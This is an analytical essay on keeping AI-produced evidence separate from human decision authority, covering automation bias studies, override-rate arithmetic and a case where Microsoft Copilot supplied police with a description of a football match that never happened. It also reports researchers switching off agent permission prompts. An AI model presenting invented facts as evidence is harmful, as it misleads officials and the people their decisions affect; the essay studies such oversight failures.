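# Separating evidence production from decision authority when AI systems feed institutional decisions

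## The idea of separating evidence from decision

Many institutions use AI systems to prepare material for decisions that a person or a board still makes. A benefits office may run software that summarises medical files, a police force may search a database for a face, and an employer may buy a program that scores job applications. This arrangement assumes that producing evidence and deciding a case are separate jobs, so that an institution can delegate the first to an AI system and keep the second.

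A warehouse worker with a back injury applies to a city office for a disability allowance. His file contains 140 pages of medical letters, forms and bank statements. The office puts the file through an AI system, which returns a two-page summary and one finding, that the man earned wages in March although he said he could not work that month. The finding is based on a bank deposit from his old employer. It is *candidate evidence*, which is material that an AI system has produced for a decision and that nobody has yet verified. The software company that built the system is the *developer* (EU law uses the word provider). The city office, which uses the system in its own work, is the *deployer*.

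Next, a clerk in a separate records unit telephones the employer to check the evidence and learns that the deposit was late holiday pay from the previous year. The clerk is a *verifier*, a person or unit that checks evidence but neither produced it nor decides on it. Some reformers would make producer, verifier and adjudicator three separate posts. If the employer's shift records had shown the man at work in March, the office would have had *independent corroboration*, which is evidence for the same conclusion that does not derive from the AI output. Notes from colleagues who had read only the summary would not count, however many there were.

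A caseworker then weighs the corrected finding and the doctors' letters against the legal test for the allowance. She holds *decision authority*, the recognised power to settle the case, including the power to reject the evidence offered. She is also a *reviewer*, someone who examines AI output before it takes effect, whether or not they also decide the case. The clerk is a reviewer too. In a small office, the caseworker would do the checking herself, so the office would have a reviewer but no verifier. Finally, the office acts on her decision by paying the allowance and sending a letter.

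Suppose an AI system replaces the clerk and the caseworker has ten times as many files. She reads the two pages, sees the March wages and refuses the claim. Her name is on the letter, and she has the formal authority to reject the finding. But if she works this way all week, her decisions in effect follow from the AI output. This change is *drift into delegation*. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. Researchers have measured this bias in experiments. An office could estimate its drift from its *override rate*, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. It could also use *seeded errors*, known mistakes placed among real cases, to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes.

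*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines deliberate delegation as a sequence of decisions that transfers responsibility and accountability along with authority. In the drifting office, authority moved without anyone deciding to transfer it, and responsibility and accountability stayed where they were.

### Where the separation comes from

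The idea is older than AI. In the early 1980s, the US Congress wanted to know whether the scientists who estimate how dangerous a chemical is should work apart from the officials who decide whether to restrict it. Regulators had been through bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and some critics feared that policy was distorting the science. The National Research Council answered in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually known as the Red Book. The report defined risk assessment as the use of the factual base to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard, and risk management as the weighing of policy alternatives and the choice of a regulatory action. An assessor asks whether a chemical causes harm, how the harm grows with the dose and how much of the chemical people are exposed to, then describes the resulting risk and its uncertainty. The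 manager considers that risk alongside engineering, cost and politics.

In 1983, a National Research Council committee asked agencies to maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and deciding how to manage them. It declined to recommend moving the assessors into a separate organisation, as an industry group and a bill in Congress had proposed. It had surveyed federal agencies and found no clear evidence that management concerns intruded less on assessments where the two staffs were more separate. Separation could also hinder necessary communication, since assessors must know which policy options are being considered before they can project exposure under each, and the deciding official needs to hear from the assessors how good the evidence is and how much the result depends on assumptions. The committee instead recommended that agencies publish a written assessment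 before each significant decision, keep the scientific basis distinct from the policy basis, obtain independent scientific review, and follow uniform guidelines for drawing inferences. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* says that a later report by the same council counted popularising the distinction as the main achievement of the 1983 scheme.

Courts have drawn a similar line between evidence and decision. In *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh*, a Scottish case of 1953, one side argued that the court had to accept its expert's conclusions because the other side had offered no scientific evidence against them. The court rejected this argument, saying that "Expert witnesses however skilled or eminent can give no more than evidence." It said the expert's duty is to supply the criteria for testing the conclusions, so that the judge or jury can form "their own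 independent judgment". A speech published by the UK Supreme Court describes this passage as a staple of English textbooks.

In England and Wales, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays them, under the rule reproduced in ACCA's *Ministry of Justice civil procedure rules Part 35* (2023). The Ministry of Justice's practice direction requires experts to summarise the range of opinion where specialists disagree and give reasons for their own view. They must also state any qualification to their opinion.

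American courts once drew the line more strictly, often barring witnesses from giving an opinion on the "ultimate issue", the question the jury had to answer. The drafters of the Federal Rules of Evidence abolished that ban, according to their notes in the U.S. Code (2010). Congress later restored part of it for criminal trials, where no expert may give an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. *§ 24.06 Ultimate Issue Rule* explains that other opinions on the ultimate issue may be admitted if they help the judge or jury.

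Evidence can therefore come very close to a verdict without replacing it, provided that the person who decides could reach a decision without relying on it. The UK Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Kennedy v Cordia* in 2016, where a health and safety expert had strayed into the question of the employer's legal duty. *Supreme Court gives guidance on the admissibility and use of expert evidence*, from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, reports that this did not trouble the court, because an experienced judge could treat the remark as a skilled witness's opinion and "make up his own mind on the legal question". A caseworker with a two-page summary and no time to open the file would find that much harder.

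### The objection that measuring is already deciding

Critics of the division object that whoever chooses what to measure, and how to present it, has already shaped the decision. The Red Book includes an example. Scientists had used three mathematical models to estimate, for one experiment, the dose of a carcinogenic nitrosamine that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. The one-hit model gave 0.03 parts per billion, the multistage model 0.04 and the multihit model 2.7. A regulator who set a limit at that level of risk would permit ninety times as much of the chemical under the multihit model as under the one-hit model, and the assessor would have chosen which model to use.

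The National Research Council committee conceded that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine, some of the choices" among methods. An assessor who believes she is exercising scientific judgment may be deciding how cautious the government should be.

The benefits claim raises problems like the nitrosamine one. Someone at the developer decided that the system should date wages by when they reach the bank rather than when the claimant earned them. Someone also decided to put a possible inconsistency at the top of the summary and the surgeon's letter on the second page. Together these choices nearly decide this man's case, though neither was made with him in mind. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, applies the objection to public agencies in general. The objectives, data and trade-offs that designers fix early on determine what a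 human reviewer later sees, so reviewing outputs addresses the effects of those choices but not the choices themselves. He calls reliance on such review the "oversight fallacy".

One reply is that assessors and decision-makers can have separate roles even if value judgments enter throughout the process. *Product, not process!*, an article on food safety, presents this argument as a conversation. A sociologist says that every risk assessment contains value judgments, since a regulator cannot set a safe limit from a dose-response curve alone. An epistemologist answers by citing the Codex Alimentarius, the international body of food standards, which calls for "a functional separation" of risk assessment and risk management to protect the integrity of the science and reduce conflicts of interest. The Codex also has risk managers set the policy for an assessment before it starts, in consultation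 with the assessors. The people with the authority to make value choices therefore make them first and openly, and the assessors work within them.

Santoro's remedy is similar. He wants public bodies to set in advance what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it must stop for a human and when it must go back for review. He would also make vendors demonstrate those limits before they win a contract.

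The reply works only if the value choices reach someone with the authority to make them. A city that buys a finished product with the rule for dating wages already built in has skipped the step that the Codex puts first, in which someone with that authority makes those choices. A careful caseworker can still help some claimants afterward, but her help does not make up for the city's failure to make the choices beforehand.

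### What AI changes

Expert evidence used to be slow and expensive to produce, which incidentally kept the people who had to read it from being overwhelmed. A specialist might spend weeks on a report that a judge could study in an afternoon. AI can now produce a report faster than a judge can study it. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that an extra output costs very little, while holding someone to account for it still takes attention to the particular case.

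In the invented office, two caseworkers each have seven hours of reading time a day, or 840 minutes between them. With 20 files a day, each file gets 42 minutes. The AI system lets the office screen 200 files a day at almost no extra cost, but if the same two people review every finding, each file gets just over four minutes. Restoring the 42 minutes would take eighteen more caseworkers, which would probably wipe out the saving that justified buying the system. The Stanford Law School essay proposes the term "accountability elasticity" for the degree to which an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows with its output. In this office, output has grown tenfold and review capacity has not grown, so on that count the elasticity is zero.

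The imbalance is worse for some kinds of evidence than others. Tomašev and colleagues note that a mathematical proof or formally verified code is easy to check, whereas open-ended research needs either a highly trusted producer or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. A clerk can confirm the date of a deposit in a minute, but it is much harder to check whether a man with a damaged spine could stand through an eight-hour shift. An office might use a second AI system to do the checking, but its output would also be candidate evidence, and someone would still have to decide how far to trust it. Tomašev and colleagues say deployers need to work out how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

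When evidence takes little effort to produce, reviewers also can no longer rely on polish to judge which files need a second look. When a junior colleague handed over a clear summary with references to the right pages, the caseworker could infer that the colleague had opened the file. That inference could be wrong, but it was easy to make and let her save her suspicion for sloppy work. The Stanford essay describes the same problem in scientific publishing, where a fabricated study can now reproduce the method, data, citations and disciplinary language of real research even though nobody did the research.

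American rule-makers have not solved a related problem. The controls on expert evidence apply to a person who testifies and faces questions. A draft Rule 707, whose opening words appear in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. On its face, the draft would have held this evidence to the test that courts already apply to experts, according to the law firm Proskauer in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, though commenters worried about its scope. In May 2026, the advisory committee's chair reported that the committee had revised the text and recommended no action for the time being (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). In June, the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study.

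### Who answers when the evidence is wrong

Suppose the warehouse worker loses his allowance over the holiday pay and then loses his flat. An *accountability gap* exists if no party both controlled the refusal and must answer for it. The AI system cannot fill this gap. A caseworker who signs a bad refusal may face consequences later, and she knows this when she signs. Engineers can retrain or switch off an AI system after a failure, but it has no career or standing to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. The title of DeBardeleben (2026), *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, refers to this difference. People therefore have to answer for the refusal, and there is more than one way this can fail to happen.

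In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of "many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a public decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. In the benefits office, an engineer chose the rule for dating wages, a purchasing officer accepted it, a manager closed the records unit and a caseworker signed. Each had some control, and each can blame the others. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. He wanted to judge each official by their own contribution, with allowance for ignorance and compulsion.

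The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People hold someone responsible for what a machine does on the understanding that this person knew how it would behave and could control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so nobody, he reasoned, has enough control to be blamed fairly. The argument is strongest for a system that keeps learning while in use. It looks weaker for the benefits office. Nobody could have foreseen this particular error, but the developer and the city could have run the system on a thousand old files, counted the errors and decided whether to go ahead. DeBardeleben considers a similar rejoinder, that society already holds firms responsible for autopilots and medical devices and can do the same here. He accepts it in part, but adds that liability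 has to lead to preventive controls and usable records before the system acts, or it takes effect mainly after the harm.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish set out the idea of the *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened. The caseworker with four minutes a file could easily be blamed in this way, because her signature is on the letter.

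The three accounts call for different responses. In Thompson's problem of many hands, a patient inquiry with good records could establish who contributed what. An inquiry could not close Matthias's gap, because on his account no one is culpable. In the situation Elish describes, an inquiry may make things worse by identifying the caseworker and stopping there. The accountability gap would then look closed to outsiders, even though the person held to account was not the one who had control.

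Police forces, insurers, credit agencies and AI developers all divide their work in some way like this, and the same four questions apply to each. Where did the institution draw the boundary between producing evidence and making decisions? What happened to that boundary in real cases? Whom did courts, regulators or employers hold responsible when the evidence was wrong? What remedies did people try, and what were the results?

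## What reviewers do with AI evidence: experiments and field records

Governments often reassure the public that a person will review the output of AI used to prepare decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that rely on such review. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, a rule that an agency can satisfy, at least on paper, by adding an employee who clicks "approve". Fourteen stress the reviewer's discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" involvement. They don't define it precisely, but they imply that the reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh everything else in the file.

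Green compared these hopes with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require of them. They reject good advice and accept bad advice, partly because judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own. Police officers monitoring a live facial recognition system in London judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Explanations of the output, which several policies recommend, sometimes made people trust wrong output more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that review works before they adopt a system. His evidence predates the widespread use of language models in offices, and later experiments support parts of his case and complicate others.

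### Following wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer may act on wrong output despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). The caseworker who refuses the warehouse worker's claim because of the March wages makes an error of commission. She would have made an error of omission if the summary had left out the surgeon's letter and she had never looked for it.

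In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

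Hospitals should not expect drops that large, because the experiment used no real AI product, nearly a third of the suggestions in its main part were wrong, and the radiologists had just watched the supposed system get ten out of ten right. The experiment shows how strongly a trusted suggestion can sway an expert against what is on the screen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

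That design had no unaided baseline, because nobody read mammograms without a suggestion. A simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals included one. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, correct AI support made correct decisions much more likely, while wrong support lowered accuracy significantly below what the same professions achieved unaided.

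In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong advice from a language model affected diagnoses by 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed about twenty hours of training in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% in the other group, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The training and the option not to consult the AI evidently did not protect them, but the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how they would have done alone.

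Professionals also ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* recounts an earlier randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement. The copilot study itself was a randomised simulation from 2026 in which physicians received suggestions while still questioning the patient. It reported a sign of overreliance.

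Results from real clinics are scarcer, but at least one is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial from 2026, tested whether physicians were adopting what a chatbot had written. If they were, their clinical notes should have differed from those of physicians without it. A classifier that tried to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about rare mistakes, since a physician who followed the chatbot only in the few cases where it was wrong would barely change the average note.

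According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. This description fits these results better than a single figure would.

### Accepting what fits a prior belief

In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments in the Netherlands, participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction about each teacher's performance, which contradicted other evidence they were given. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, both in the first study, with 605 participants, and in the second, with 904.

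These findings are compatible with the mammogram figures, because Dratsch and colleagues measured how strongly wrong advice influences a reader, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured whether advice has more influence because it comes from an algorithm. A caseworker might defer to any confidently written two-page summary, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so an office that replaced its AI system with a hurried junior colleague could have much the same problem.

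The second Dutch study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or a person had made the prediction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to accept advice that matches what people already suspect "selective adherence".

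Neither pattern appeared in their third study, of 1,345 civil servants. The study ran soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the pattern could return as the memory fades. But the study cannot separate that explanation from a simpler one, that these civil servants would have shown neither pattern even without the scandal.

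Selective adherence makes it hard for a manager to tell whether review works. A caseworker who distrusts people with back injuries might accept the finding about March wages at once, then spend half an hour disputing a finding in another claimant's favour. She would look vigilant because she rejected plenty of AI output. Green cites American research in which judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

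### Too many files and too little time

In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made assessments with AI advice, and the AI's prediction influenced their final judgments more when they were under time pressure. Pathologists who reported more professional experience relied on the AI less, which protected them from bad advice but may also have led them to disregard some good advice. Reliance also rose with the pathologists' confidence in their decisions, so a supervisor learns little by asking a reviewer whether she feels sure.

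Reviewers also tend to defer more when an output is harder to corroborate independently, according to research summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In the benefits office, automation bias is therefore likely to be worse for a finding about whether a man can stand through a shift than for one about the date of a deposit, even though independent corroboration would be more valuable for the first.

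Some reviewers work under much greater time pressure than laboratory experiments impose. Doctors at one American health insurer spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to ProPublica. At that speed, how much reviewers trust the evidence hardly matters, because they don't have time even to open the medical file.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases officials should act on and what step to take next. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about it in 2024 through freedom-of-information requests. Officials have to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool and says that a caseworker considers each recommendation on its merits.

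Suppose the benefits office adopted the same arrangement and a written reason took six minutes. The caseworker has just over four minutes per file, so justifying a rejection would take longer than the time allowed for the whole case. Writing reasons for ten rejections would take an hour of her seven-hour day. When she accepted a recommendation, the office could not tell whether she agreed with it or was too tired to reject it. The IPIC documents show that the incentive exists, but they do not measure how officials respond to it.

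There is a decent argument for requiring reasons for overrides. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Requiring a written reason might discourage careless overrides, and it leaves a record for an appeal. Some American agencies require both a written justification and a supervisor's approval, a practice Green says researchers should test. But a careless acceptance can harm a claimant as much as a careless override. An office that asks for reasons only when staff disagree makes disagreeing harder without any evidence that the mistakes are in the overrides.

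Staff in two other public systems rarely overrode the algorithm. From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change a profile and did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. It reported that clerks left profiles unchanged partly because they lacked time and feared how supervisors would react. Poland abandoned the scheme in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against the scheme's legal basis. In Catalonia, an algorithm called RisCanvi rates the risk that prisoners will reoffend or be violent. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2021 that prison staff departed from its rating in 3.2% of cases.

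Those figures look like drift into delegation. They could also, in principle, describe good algorithms that gave staff little to correct.

### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who use AI may lose the ability to catch mistakes they could once have caught. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish endoscopy centres, where doctors perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. From late 2021, an AI system highlighted suspicious tissue on the screen in some procedures. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. In these colonoscopies, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

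The study was observational, so it does not establish that the AI caused the fall of six percentage points in three months. A fall that large among experienced doctors would be alarming if the AI did cause it. Nobody assigned doctors or patients to the two periods at random, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled between them, so tired doctors might explain some of the fall. The doctors were also searching for growths themselves, which is a different task from checking an AI system's finding. Establishing how much skill people lose, and whether they recover it when they practise, would take a longer study with a comparison group.

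The general argument is older than the colonoscopy study. Green draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", which observed that an organisation adopts a machine because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its errors. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a commentary from July 2026, adds that reviewers keep their competence through practice, which the AI system takes away. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts without drafting any may no longer notice a missing clause. This mechanism is plausible but still lacks good measurements outside medicine.

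A very accurate system makes this problem harder to see. If the AI is wrong in one file out of a thousand, the caseworker can lose most of her ability to spot errors before anyone has a chance to notice.

### What an override rate can reveal

Institutions often point to their override rate as evidence that staff review AI output properly, and critics point to low rates as evidence that they do not. Both need more information than the rate contains. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The override rate r is then

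r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The first term counts useful corrections and the second counts new mistakes. Two hypothetical reviewers could have almost the same overall rate but very different mixes of the two.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (e) | 5% | 1% |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 20% | 90% |
| Share of correct outputs wrongly overridden (f) | 1% | 1% |
| Override rate (r) | 1.95% | 1.89% |
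| AI errors in 10,000 cases | 500 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 100 | 90 |
| Errors missed | 400 | 10 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 95 | 99 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 495 | 109 |

The first reviewer misses 400 errors and the second misses 10, but a manager who saw only their override rates would think they were equally careful.

In the bottom row, the first reviewer, who catches one error in five, reduces the total number of wrong decisions slightly, from 500 to 495. The second catches nine errors in ten but raises the total from 100 to 109, because the system she reviews is so accurate that her wrong overrides outnumber her correct ones. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only when e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors has to keep her false overrides below about 0.9% of correct outputs. An institution might still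 want her, because wrongly refusing a disabled man his allowance may be much worse than wrongly granting one, and a simple count weights them equally.

A low override rate does become informative when an outsider has some idea of the error rate. Each caught error requires an override, so the share of errors caught (d) can be no higher than the override rate (r) divided by the error rate (e). If the Polish algorithm put even 5% of people in the wrong profile, clerks who changed 0.58% of profiles caught at most about 12% of the errors. For the clerks to have caught most of the errors, the algorithm would have had to be wrong for only about one person in a hundred. The same calculation does not show whether reviewers in Catalonia caught most errors. If staff wrongly override 1% of correct ratings, an override rate of 3.2% fits both a system that is wrong in 2.5% of cases with staff who catch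 nine errors in ten, and a system that is wrong in 20% of cases with staff who catch about one in eight.

The formula also treats d as fixed, although some errors are much harder for reviewers to catch than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) analyzes this problem for software, where one AI model writes code and another tests it. If the tester's misses are unrelated to the writer's errors, the share of flaws that escape is the product of the two models' failure rates. If both models do badly on the same hard cases, the share is higher by the covariance between those rates.

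Suppose half the files in the benefits office are easy and half are hard. The AI system is wrong in 1% of easy files and 9% of hard ones, an average of 5%. The caseworker misses 10% of errors in easy files and 70% in hard ones, an average of 40%. An undetected error then remains in 3.2% of all files, or 320 in 10,000. Multiplying the averages gives only 2%, or 200 files, because it ignores that the caseworker misses a larger share of errors in hard files, where the AI system makes most of its mistakes. For the same reason, a reviewer may do better on seeded errors than on the system's own. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the AI system's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check, since the verdict affects what the person notices.

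### When review improves decisions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of evidence. This meta-analysis pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

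The average matters less than whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's alone, with a g of −0.54. One set of experiments shows this contrast with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying images of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI, but the pooled data do not test this hypothesis directly.

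Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help reviewers, made no significant difference on average. Results varied widely between experiments, and known factors account for only part of the variation.

AI systems have improved since those experiments. The World Economic Forum commentary cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. A GPT-4 baseline scored 39% in late 2023, and the leading model scored about 94% by 2026. If the pattern in the meta-analysis still holds, adding a human reviewer will now lower accuracy on more tasks than before. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that an institution may still have legal or ethical reasons to keep a person involved. In that case, the relevant comparison is between people working with AI and people working alone.

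Researchers have studied people reviewing an AI's answer far more often than people making a decision with evidence that an AI has gathered. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each decided the whole case, and the person made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments gave them different parts of the task in advance. Those three did slightly better on average (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the difference could easily be chance.

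*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a more realistic test, a randomised trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai and colleagues had first examined the trial a year earlier. When someone is arrested there, a judge decides whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers gave the judge the scores and recommendation in a random half of cases.

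Without seeing the recommendation, judges made the decision it would have advised in 69.9% of 943 cases. When they saw it, they agreed in 75.5% of 948 cases. The tool therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement would have happened anyway. Without a control group, an office can't tell from its override rate how much of the agreement is due to the tool.

Measuring whether the decisions were any good is harder, because when a judge demands bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. The court can count the people who offend after being released without bail, but it can't count those who were asked for bail and would not have offended. The rate of this second error equals the share of all arrested people who would not offend if released without bail, minus the share whom the judge released without bail and who did not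 offend. Random assignment makes the first share the same with and without the tool, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. They can therefore calculate the difference without knowing either rate.

The tool did not significantly change the judges' error rate. The tool alone would have made worse decisions than the judges on missed court dates and violent crime, largely because it would have demanded cash bail from more people who posed no problem. A language model that the researchers tried as a replacement also did worse. So the judges protected defendants from a harsh tool, whereas in Green's detention figures the judges were harsher than the algorithm. Whether review helps seems to depend on the judges and the tool.

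Good reviewers may know things the algorithm does not, which could explain part of this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, describes a study of 62 judges in which a minority outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address predicted little. The sample is small, but the contrast suggests that extra information helps only reviewers who can tell which parts of it matter. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a newer trial in Utah that recorded everything the judge could see, including the written police account of the arrest, which should let researchers study more directly what judges do with such information.

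Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the clearest field case of people catching an algorithm's errors. They decide which reports of neglect to investigate, and they see a score for the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compared decisions on those calls with decisions on others and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. The workers had also heard what the caller said and could consult records themselves, so the score was not their only information about the family.

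Accountability can also help. *Computer Says No* (2021) reviews research showing that people who expect to justify their decisions examine them more thoroughly and take in more information, and it suggests putting reviewers in direct contact with the people their decisions affect. Accountability seems unlikely to help the caseworker with four minutes a file, because it may make her want to open the medical letters but does not give her time to read them. Another promising technique is to have reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the AI's suggestion, which Green says has improved results in some experiments.

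### Who proposed and who chose

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a language model for research and engineering, includes a survey of the people who built the model with the help of AI agents. The survey covered 769 tasks and 56 participants, and asked separately who had proposed an option and who had selected it. Most records of AI use do not preserve this distinction.

For methods and technical settings, the most common pattern was for AI to propose and a person to select (55.4% of decisions). Across all decisions of this kind, people made the final choice in 85.5% and AI in 9.2%. For goals and scope, AI made only 16.9% of the proposals, and people made the final choice in 93.4% of cases. Even in the 151 tasks that participants said they could not have done without AI, a person selected the final goal 95.4% of the time. These figures suggest that people kept decision authority while AI produced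 many of the options they chose from.

In the same survey, participants discarded only 1% of the main AI outputs, but 56.5% were substantially revised. In three-quarters of those revisions, the AI did the rewriting after a person gave feedback. Participants could therefore appear to approve outputs almost automatically or to supervise them closely, depending on whether rejections or revisions are counted as overrides.

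Neither would show how well the participants understood what they approved. Among 22 participants, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5 over four weeks in August and September 2026. The report concedes that each human decision now rests on more agent work than one person can closely inspect. It also says that many researchers switched off the steps at which agents ask for permission, because the interruptions slowed long runs. These researchers expanded the agents' authority for convenience, without anyone having decided where its limits should be.

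Self-reports cannot establish how those choices were made. A participant who compared five alternatives and one who accepted the first on the screen could both truthfully say that a person chose the method. People may also remember their part as larger than it was, particularly when describing their professional judgment. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) makes a similar criticism of research on the public's use of AI advice, most of which measures willingness or self-reported use instead of observed reliance. To learn how far the proposals steered the choices, the Atria Dawn team would have had to withhold some proposals at random and compare what people chose with and without them, as the researchers in Dane County did with the risk scores.

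## The Birmingham football fan ban and a false AI search result

In October 2025, on the advice of West Midlands Police, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. Some of the police's claims came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web, and one of them described a match that never took place. In most of the experiments above, the doctors and judges knew that a machine had made the suggestion, whereas the Birmingham group had every reason to think it was reading police intelligence.

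Councils in England convene safety advisory groups, where the police, the club and other bodies discuss the risks of an event. The group advises, and the council can act on the advice through the ground's safety certificate. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of an inquiry by MPs, therefore places ultimate responsibility with Birmingham City Council. Formally, the police supplied evidence and a preferred option, the group examined them, and the council had the authority to decide. But the committee found that the police were the main driver of the outcome, and that most people involved spoke of the group's advice as the decision itself.

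### What the police told the group, and when

The police knew early that the match would be difficult. On 5 September they received intelligence they rated high-confidence about tension between local people and the visiting fans. Some residents had talked of arming themselves. The force still planned for away supporters to attend.

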